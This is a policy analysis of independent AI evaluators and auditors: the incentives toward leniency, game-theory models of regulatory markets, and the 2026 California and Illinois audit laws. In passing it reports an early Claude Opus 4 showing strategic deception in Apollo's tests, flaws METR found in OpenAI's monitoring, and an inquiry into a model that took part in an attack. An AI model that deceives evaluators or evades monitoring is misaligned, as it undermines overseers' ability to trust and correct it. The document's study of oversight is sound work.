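In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the market for AI evaluators to bond ratings before 2008. Developers, like bond issuers, might shop for evaluators who cause little trouble.

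DeAngelo's argument about company auditors, applied roughly to evaluators, implies that one with four equally valuable clients would stay honest only if the chance of exposure were above 25%. OpenAI accounts for 12 of Apollo's 16 listed assessments, and if those counts reflected the value of the clients, the threshold for Apollo to stay honest about OpenAI would be 75%. The counts are a crude measure because they leave out Apollo's other funding and research, as well as its staff's concern about the dangers they study, which may matter more to them than the next contract. METR has a further reason to be honest, since its donors might stop giving if they found that it had hidden a danger.

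The published record doesn't suggest that evaluators always lose a client after a harsh report. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic had Apollo test another model that September and a third in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of the third model, and by August its list showed no later work for Anthropic, though either side could have had other reasons for that. OpenAI signed its November agreement with METR less than a month after METR published its summary of the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

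These examples can't rule out subtler pressure. A developer can keep an evaluator but narrow what it examines, and the evaluator can soften its wording without hiding a result. The examples also don't cover evaluators that developers quietly decided not to invite.

Using several teams could counteract this, because they may notice different faults and can expose each other's omissions. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to admit multiple groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. If each team independently found half of a model's serious faults, three teams would together find 87.5% of them. If one team concealed a fault, a second would have a 50% chance of finding it, which would be enough to keep the evaluator with four equal clients honest.

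This depends on the teams examining the same things. OpenAI gave its four assessors mostly different subjects, which covers more areas but provides little cross-checking. If only one team examines an area, a fault there still has a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Apollo's and METR's subjects overlap somewhat, since both will look for misbehaviour that arises in training. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests rather than the other assessors' work.

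METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published a joint Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. With four companies taking part, one company's withdrawal would have been conspicuous and wouldn't have ended the project. METR could also compare the companies on a common basis.

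No data show sorting in this market. The evaluators' lists of work, the disclosures and the press accounts don't record which evaluators a developer considered or rejected, or which customers relied on which reports. The largest developers use overlapping groups of evaluators, so their choices give no sign that careful developers hire different evaluators than careless ones do. Customers and the public don't choose the evaluator, so they could sort only by choosing developers based on who tested them. Measuring sorting would require records of which evaluators developers rejected and what customers read before buying, as well as repeat tests to show which evaluations were careful.

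### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Siegel-Singh also wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund. An evaluator paid this way wouldn't lose its fee for displeasing one developer, and small groups could take on work that no client wants to pay for.

If the six companies that signed the Accord each paid $10 million a year, the total of $60 million would be close to what METR raised in six months, and small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that leading developers have raised. Finding the money is probably easier than deciding who controls it. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could threaten to leave the fund after a harsh report. If each developer still picked its own evaluator, lenient evaluators would get more work no matter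 who paid them.

METR already takes no fees from developers, so its experience indicates what a fund would leave unchanged. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI still decided whom to invite, which dates were in scope and which information to redact. A fund would need authority over at least some of these decisions. The pollution trial in Gujarat introduced central payment along with several other changes, so it doesn't show what central payment would achieve by itself.

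A fund could solve a narrower problem in the inquiry, where the evaluators had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. If the fund paid for the computing, they could use a model from outside the company under investigation to read the transcripts. If the developer didn't want to send confidential material to a rival, the evaluators could run a freely downloadable model on the developer's premises. This would still need the developer's consent.

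## Laws and proposals that license AI evaluators

A developer that dislikes a strict evaluator can invite a more lenient one next time, unless evaluators need a government licence and lenient ones don't qualify. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes in detail how such licensing could work, an idea the two first published in 2019. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, a developer that such a system would regulate.

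### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose that a government decide what results it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license competing private organisations that can deliver them. Every company the government wants to regulate would have to hire one of these private regulators, which could set rules for its clients, monitor them and fine them. They argue that legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that industry standards bodies aren't accountable to voters.

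Hadfield and Clark would let companies switch regulators, and they rely on the licence to keep regulators from attracting clients by being lenient. A regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence, so regulators can compete on cost and efficiency but not by protecting the public less. In the worked model, a licence that only careful vendors could get would close the quality gap, because a clinic could pick any vendor and still get careful review. But regulators would have little reason to do better than the licence requires, since clients would mostly compare prices. Quality would therefore depend on how much the government demands and how well it can measure the results.

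It can be easy to measure whether a private regulator is meeting its target. Suppose the cars under each regulator cover 100 million miles a year, and the government allows one accident per million miles. If a regulator meets the target, its cars will have about 100 accidents a year, give or take 10. If its cars have 50% more accidents, the total will be about 150, so the government could detect the problem from a single year's figures.

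Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models is a much harder case. They would license firms that do red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) to keep people from using models to make biological weapons. Even a careless firm might go many years without a disaster, so a clean record would be weak evidence of care, as with the hospital's monitor. Hadfield and Clark would instead have a group of experts judge each firm's technology and performance. The government then has to become an informed principal itself, for example by repeating some of the tests.

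Governments may not pay for this expertise. Hadfield and Clark cite the bond rating agencies, which before 2008 had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. They also cite the American aviation regulator, whose oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. Licensing would at least give officials fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

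The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Adding regulators to a small market also makes each one more dependent on its clients. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord split evenly among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients. By DeAngelo's argument about auditors, a regulator with two equally valuable clients would stay honest only if the chance of exposure were above 50%. For a single regulator with all six clients, the threshold would be only about 17%, but it would have no rival to push it to improve.

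A global market would give regulators more clients. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company can sell in several countries if it picks a regulator they all accept. Poorer countries could rely on the checks that richer ones make, as clinics in the worked model relied on hospitals. This works only if the regulator is equally careful everywhere. A regulator that knew which governments never test its results could neglect its work in those countries.

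### Paying regulators for vigilance

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, tested the idea with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned more for others. In their model of regulators and AI companies, each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality regulator loses 1 unit of payoff for each company it oversees and catches some unsafe companies, while a low-quality one breaks even and catches none.

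Companies see the regulator's choice and race to build a new AI system. A company can take precautions always, never, or only under a high-quality regulator. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gain. The regulator slows down any unsafe company it catches.

In an invented example, winning the race at the safe speed is worth 100. An unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast, so its prize arrives sooner and is worth 150, but it has a 50% chance of disaster. If only one company is unsafe, it wins the race, with an expected payoff of 75.

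| | Regulator catches nobody | Regulator catches half of unsafe companies |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies safe | 50 each | 50 each |
| Safe company with an unsafe rival | 0 | 50 |
| Unsafe company with a safe rival | 75 | 37.5 |
| Both companies unsafe | 37.5 each | 28 each |

*Average payoffs, ignoring the small cost of safety measures and assuming that a company drops out of the race if caught.*

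When the regulator catches nobody, each company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Each then gets 37.5, although each would get 50 if both were safe. When the regulator catches half of the unsafe companies, each company does better by being safe. In this example, being safe becomes the better choice once the detection rate passes one third.

More generally, let r be the risk of disaster, s the speed advantage and h the chance that the regulator catches an unsafe company. With the same simplifications, the model's payoffs imply that companies settle on safety if

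(1 − r)s < (1 + 2h) / ((3 + h)(1 − h)).

With no detection, the right-hand side is 1/3. The companies' combined payoff is higher under safety whenever (1 − r)s is below 1, so when it is between 1/3 and 1, companies choose to be unsafe even though they would all gain from safety. (Bova and colleagues print these two thresholds with the inequality signs reversed, but their payoffs give the versions here.) A detection rate of about 45% is enough to make companies choose safety throughout this range. A higher rate would also slow companies down in cases where the extra speed is worth the risk under the model's payoffs, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. Those payoffs include only the companies' own gains, so a disaster that also hurt other people would justify more caution.

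The government can't tell the two kinds of regulator apart when it pays them. Bova and colleagues compare three ways to pay. The figures below assume that the payment is 2 per company and that companies behave safely only under a high-quality regulator.

| Government's payment | High-quality regulator earns | Low-quality regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment for every company | 1 | 2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
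| Payment unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 1 | 0 |

The flat payment rewards both regulators equally, so the one that spends less on staff profits more. The bounty fails, despite seeming efficient, because a good regulator deters its clients from being unsafe and then has nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend the third method, "vigilant incentives", because it pays a regulator for successful deterrence.

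This method works only if the government discovers the unsafe companies that regulators miss. If it discovers a fraction q of them, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time. With a payment of g, a regulator gains from being high-quality only if g × q is more than 1. At a discovery rate of 50%, the payment has to exceed 2, and at 5% it has to exceed 20. Bova and colleagues conclude that regulatory markets balance safety and overregulation better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain, but that the government still needs strong monitoring of its own.

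The model leaves out the race to leniency, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. In the example, a company with a safe rival would get 75 under a low-quality regulator and 50 under a high-quality one, so it would pay up to 25 for leniency. A regulator that took the 25 and saved the 1 that care costs would gain 26. At a discovery rate of 5%, the government's payment would then have to exceed 520, instead of 20, to keep the regulator careful. This figure depends on the invented prize, but the problem would be worst where the prize is largest, as in frontier AI. The simulations also have 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than the frontier market has.

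### When users notice who the regulator is

Users could make leniency less attractive. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trust AI Regulation?* that "discerning users" are vital for trust and for effective regulation. The racing example shows one way they could matter. If a share d of users refuse any AI system whose developer has a low-quality regulator, the unsafe company's payoff falls from 75 to 75 × (1 − d). Once more than a third of users are discerning, this is less than the 50 the company would get by being safe. If it then chooses to be safe, less attentive users benefit too, because everyone uses the same system.

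This works only if discerning users know which regulators are strict, and ordinary customers of frontier developers lack that information. People who never use the system but would suffer in a disaster also have no business to take elsewhere.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and AI developers and treats trust as checking a partner's behaviour less often. If users trust completely and stop checking, developers can shift more and more risk onto them. The paper recommends making checks cheaper. That helps only users who can understand the results, though, so a naive clinic might need someone else to do the checking.

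### What California and Illinois enacted

California's SB 813 was initially close to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. In one version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models for three years at a time. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

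That presumption would have given developers a reason to buy certification, but also to shop for a lenient certifier. If a developer expected to pay $20 million in damages and a certificate would halve that, the certificate would be worth $10 million however carefully the certifier had looked, and injured people would bear the losses if the certifier was careless. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a damages case but doesn't decide it.

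Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 is stricter in that, from 2029, anyone must register with the agency before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows. This rule probably wouldn't cover a test of a model's dangerous abilities that has nothing to do with legal compliance.

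In July, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). The most useful summary of the law, SB 315, is in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote just before the Illinois governor signed SB 315. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, including whether they follow their own published safety framework. This duty is narrower than having an outsider test the model.

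| | SB 813, California | AB 1405, California | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must buy an audit | Nobody | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
| Who chooses the auditor | The client | The client, from registered auditors | The developer |
| Who pays | The assessed party may, but not according to the result | The assessed party may pay a reasonable fee | The developer hires the auditor |
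| Competence and independence | The agency will set criteria for expertise and conflicts of interest | The team must have the necessary skills and no relationship likely to impair its judgement | Auditors follow accepted standards and list their conflicts of interest |
| What becomes public | The agency's criteria | Auditors' registration details and methods, with trade secrets removed | A high-level summary of the findings |
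| Who checks the auditor | The agency, which can suspend or end a designation | The agency, which may investigate complaints and remove an auditor | State agencies can read the full report |

All three laws let the audited party, or whoever commissions the audit, choose the auditor. They ban or expose some conflicts of interest but not the most common one, the auditor's hope of being hired again. Neither California law requires the back-checks that made false readings risky for auditors in Gujarat, and the summary of the Illinois law doesn't mention any.

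AB 1405 relies heavily on complaints. The auditor has to give its report to the client, but not to the state or the public. A client has no reason to complain about a lenient report, and outsiders who never see the report won't know if something is wrong with it. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report misconduct. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, so an inspector could examine it later. But because the law permits inspections without scheduling any, a careless auditor may not fear one.

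The audit report must state what the auditor didn't examine and what access it lacked. This could help a hospital considering an AI agent if it asked the developer for the whole report, but a hospital that didn't know to ask might see only the developer's description. In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive more detail than customers do, including the audit's methods and the names of the people involved. They could notice a weak audit that customers would miss if they employed someone who could recognise one.

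The legislature weakened one independence rule in AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends. It also bars people from auditing systems they built, or work they had a major part in during the past year as the client's employee.

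According to Hadfield and Clark, the European Union's AI Act refers to adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models but leaves most technical details to standards written by industry bodies. The EU's AI Office is expected to help set requirements for generative AI. Requiring a test doesn't settle who performs it or who pays for it, and both affect how far customers can trust the result. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that standards which EU law uses to define compliance must be free to the public. By contrast, Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards and had to agree not to share them. With free access, a clinic could learn what an auditor was supposed to do, but not whether the auditor did it.

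### One public grade or two

The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission and two tiers of standards. The minimum standard would have covered what state law requires, and the advanced standard would have covered systems that went well beyond those requirements. A more select group of auditors would have assessed systems against the advanced standard. The final version dropped both the commission and the tiers.

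The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, argued that the advanced tier would let developers prove they had exceeded the minimum. This is plausible, because if developers with good systems sought the advanced grade, wary buyers could treat its absence as a bad sign. But naive buyers might think either grade meant the system was safe, even though the lower one would mean little more than that it was legal.

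The final laws still have two tiers of auditor, those designated by the state and those only registered. Suppose every designated vendor does careful review, worth 9 to a clinic at a cost of 4, and every merely registered vendor does careless review, worth 3 at a cost of 1. If competition holds prices to cost, a wary clinic can now choose careful review and gain 5, instead of the 2 it would gain from careless review. The designation makes the clinic as well off as the hospital, even though the clinic still can't judge the work.

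Some buyers would still choose the lower tier. A clinic with only 40% as much to lose would value careful review at 3.6, less than its cost, and would sensibly pick the cheaper kind. Its choice would reflect how much it needs careful review rather than how much it knows. But if patients would bear most of the loss, the clinic may undervalue careful review and pick the cheaper kind when its patients would want the careful one. Sorting buyers into official tiers could then still harm patients.

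The benefit also depends on designating the right vendors. If a third of designated vendors were careless and charged 4 like the rest, the average review would be worth 7 and clinics would gain 3 on average instead of 5. If half were careless, clinics would gain only 2, no more than from openly careless review. Clinics might also trust the label more than they would have trusted the vendor's own promises. AB 1405 could increase this trust, because auditors must show their registration number in all their advertising, while the notice that registration is not a state endorsement appears on the agency's website, where naive clinics are less likely to see it.

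### Capture, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers could influence both individual auditors and the licensing system. SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems best, and those from one company may object to a standard that favours another. But the companies share an interest in lenient standards, which competition between them doesn't remove.

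Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They hope competing regulators will expose each other, which requires access to each other's results. Under AB 1405, auditors can compare their rivals' published methods but can't see their rivals' reports. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the work.

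Anthropic proposed stronger rules in June 2026, according to the Assembly committee. Developers of advanced AI would have to give an independent evaluator their unredacted risk reports and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's claims, and could generally publish what it liked except confidential information. It couldn't have a financial interest in the developer. Under such rules, a wary customer could learn much more than from a private report or a high-level summary, though it would still have to trust that the evaluator had worked carefully.

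Mandatory audits are a greater burden for small developers because much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the client's revenue. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, but 10% for a company with revenue of $10 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers, and California avoids it by not requiring audits. But if large customers start to insist on audits by designated organisations, small developers may have to buy them anyway.

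Licensing can also be expensive for small auditors. The state agency expected a July 2025 version of AB 1405 to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 registered auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The final law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry but doesn't say how to divide them among auditors. A flat fee could drive out small specialists and leave developers with fewer auditors to choose from.

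Qualified auditors are already scarce. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, follow clear standards and face legal consequences for misconduct. Supporters agreed that these were missing but saw their absence as a reason to pass the bill. BSA, a software industry group, argued that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws would help businesses find auditors and were a first step towards requiring more audits.

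A shortage of auditors gives them some independence, since an auditor with a waiting list can replace a client who leaves. The shortage can also make them rush, and a deadline for mandatory audits would increase the pressure. AB 1405 eases the shortage by letting licensed accountants meet many of its requirements through their own professional rules. Accountants have experience checking a company's controls, but finding a dangerous ability in a model takes different skills. A licence also doesn't guarantee that the audit work gets done, as the case of the accounting firm BF Borgers shows.

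Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology adds that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. A developer that chooses to invite an evaluator may cooperate more fully, but a voluntary system also lets developers refuse evaluation. The Illinois law will require audits of some developers that would never have volunteered, and some of them will probably give their auditors little help.

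### Undecided rules in California and Washington

Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators to work inside the most advanced AI companies, and whether it should define an adequate audit. He asked for the group's recommendations in November 2026. A definition would give the agency a standard to check audits against. Without one, an auditor could skip most of the difficult tests and still claim to have followed industry practice.

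The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside audits of frontier developers across the United States. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. It hadn't advanced by 10 September, according to MLex, and later that month Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote. The bill would override state laws that place new duties on developers concerning frontier audits, so it could displace rules like those in Illinois. California's new laws might survive because they mostly regulate auditors.

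OpenAI and Anthropic supported the laws in both states but want national standards. TechNet, a trade group, warned that developers could otherwise face conflicting state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut are pursuing their own versions. A single federal standard would be easier to follow, but if it were too lenient, no state could show what a stricter one would achieve.

A draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June came closer to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A federal centre would have licensed verification organisations, received their results and revoked the licences of those that broke the rules. Large developers would have had to hire one of these organisations twice a year. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each did so, the centre would receive 12 reports a year, or three from each of four organisations. The centre couldn't tell from three favourable reports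 whether an organisation was lenient or its clients were careful unless it repeated some of the tests itself.
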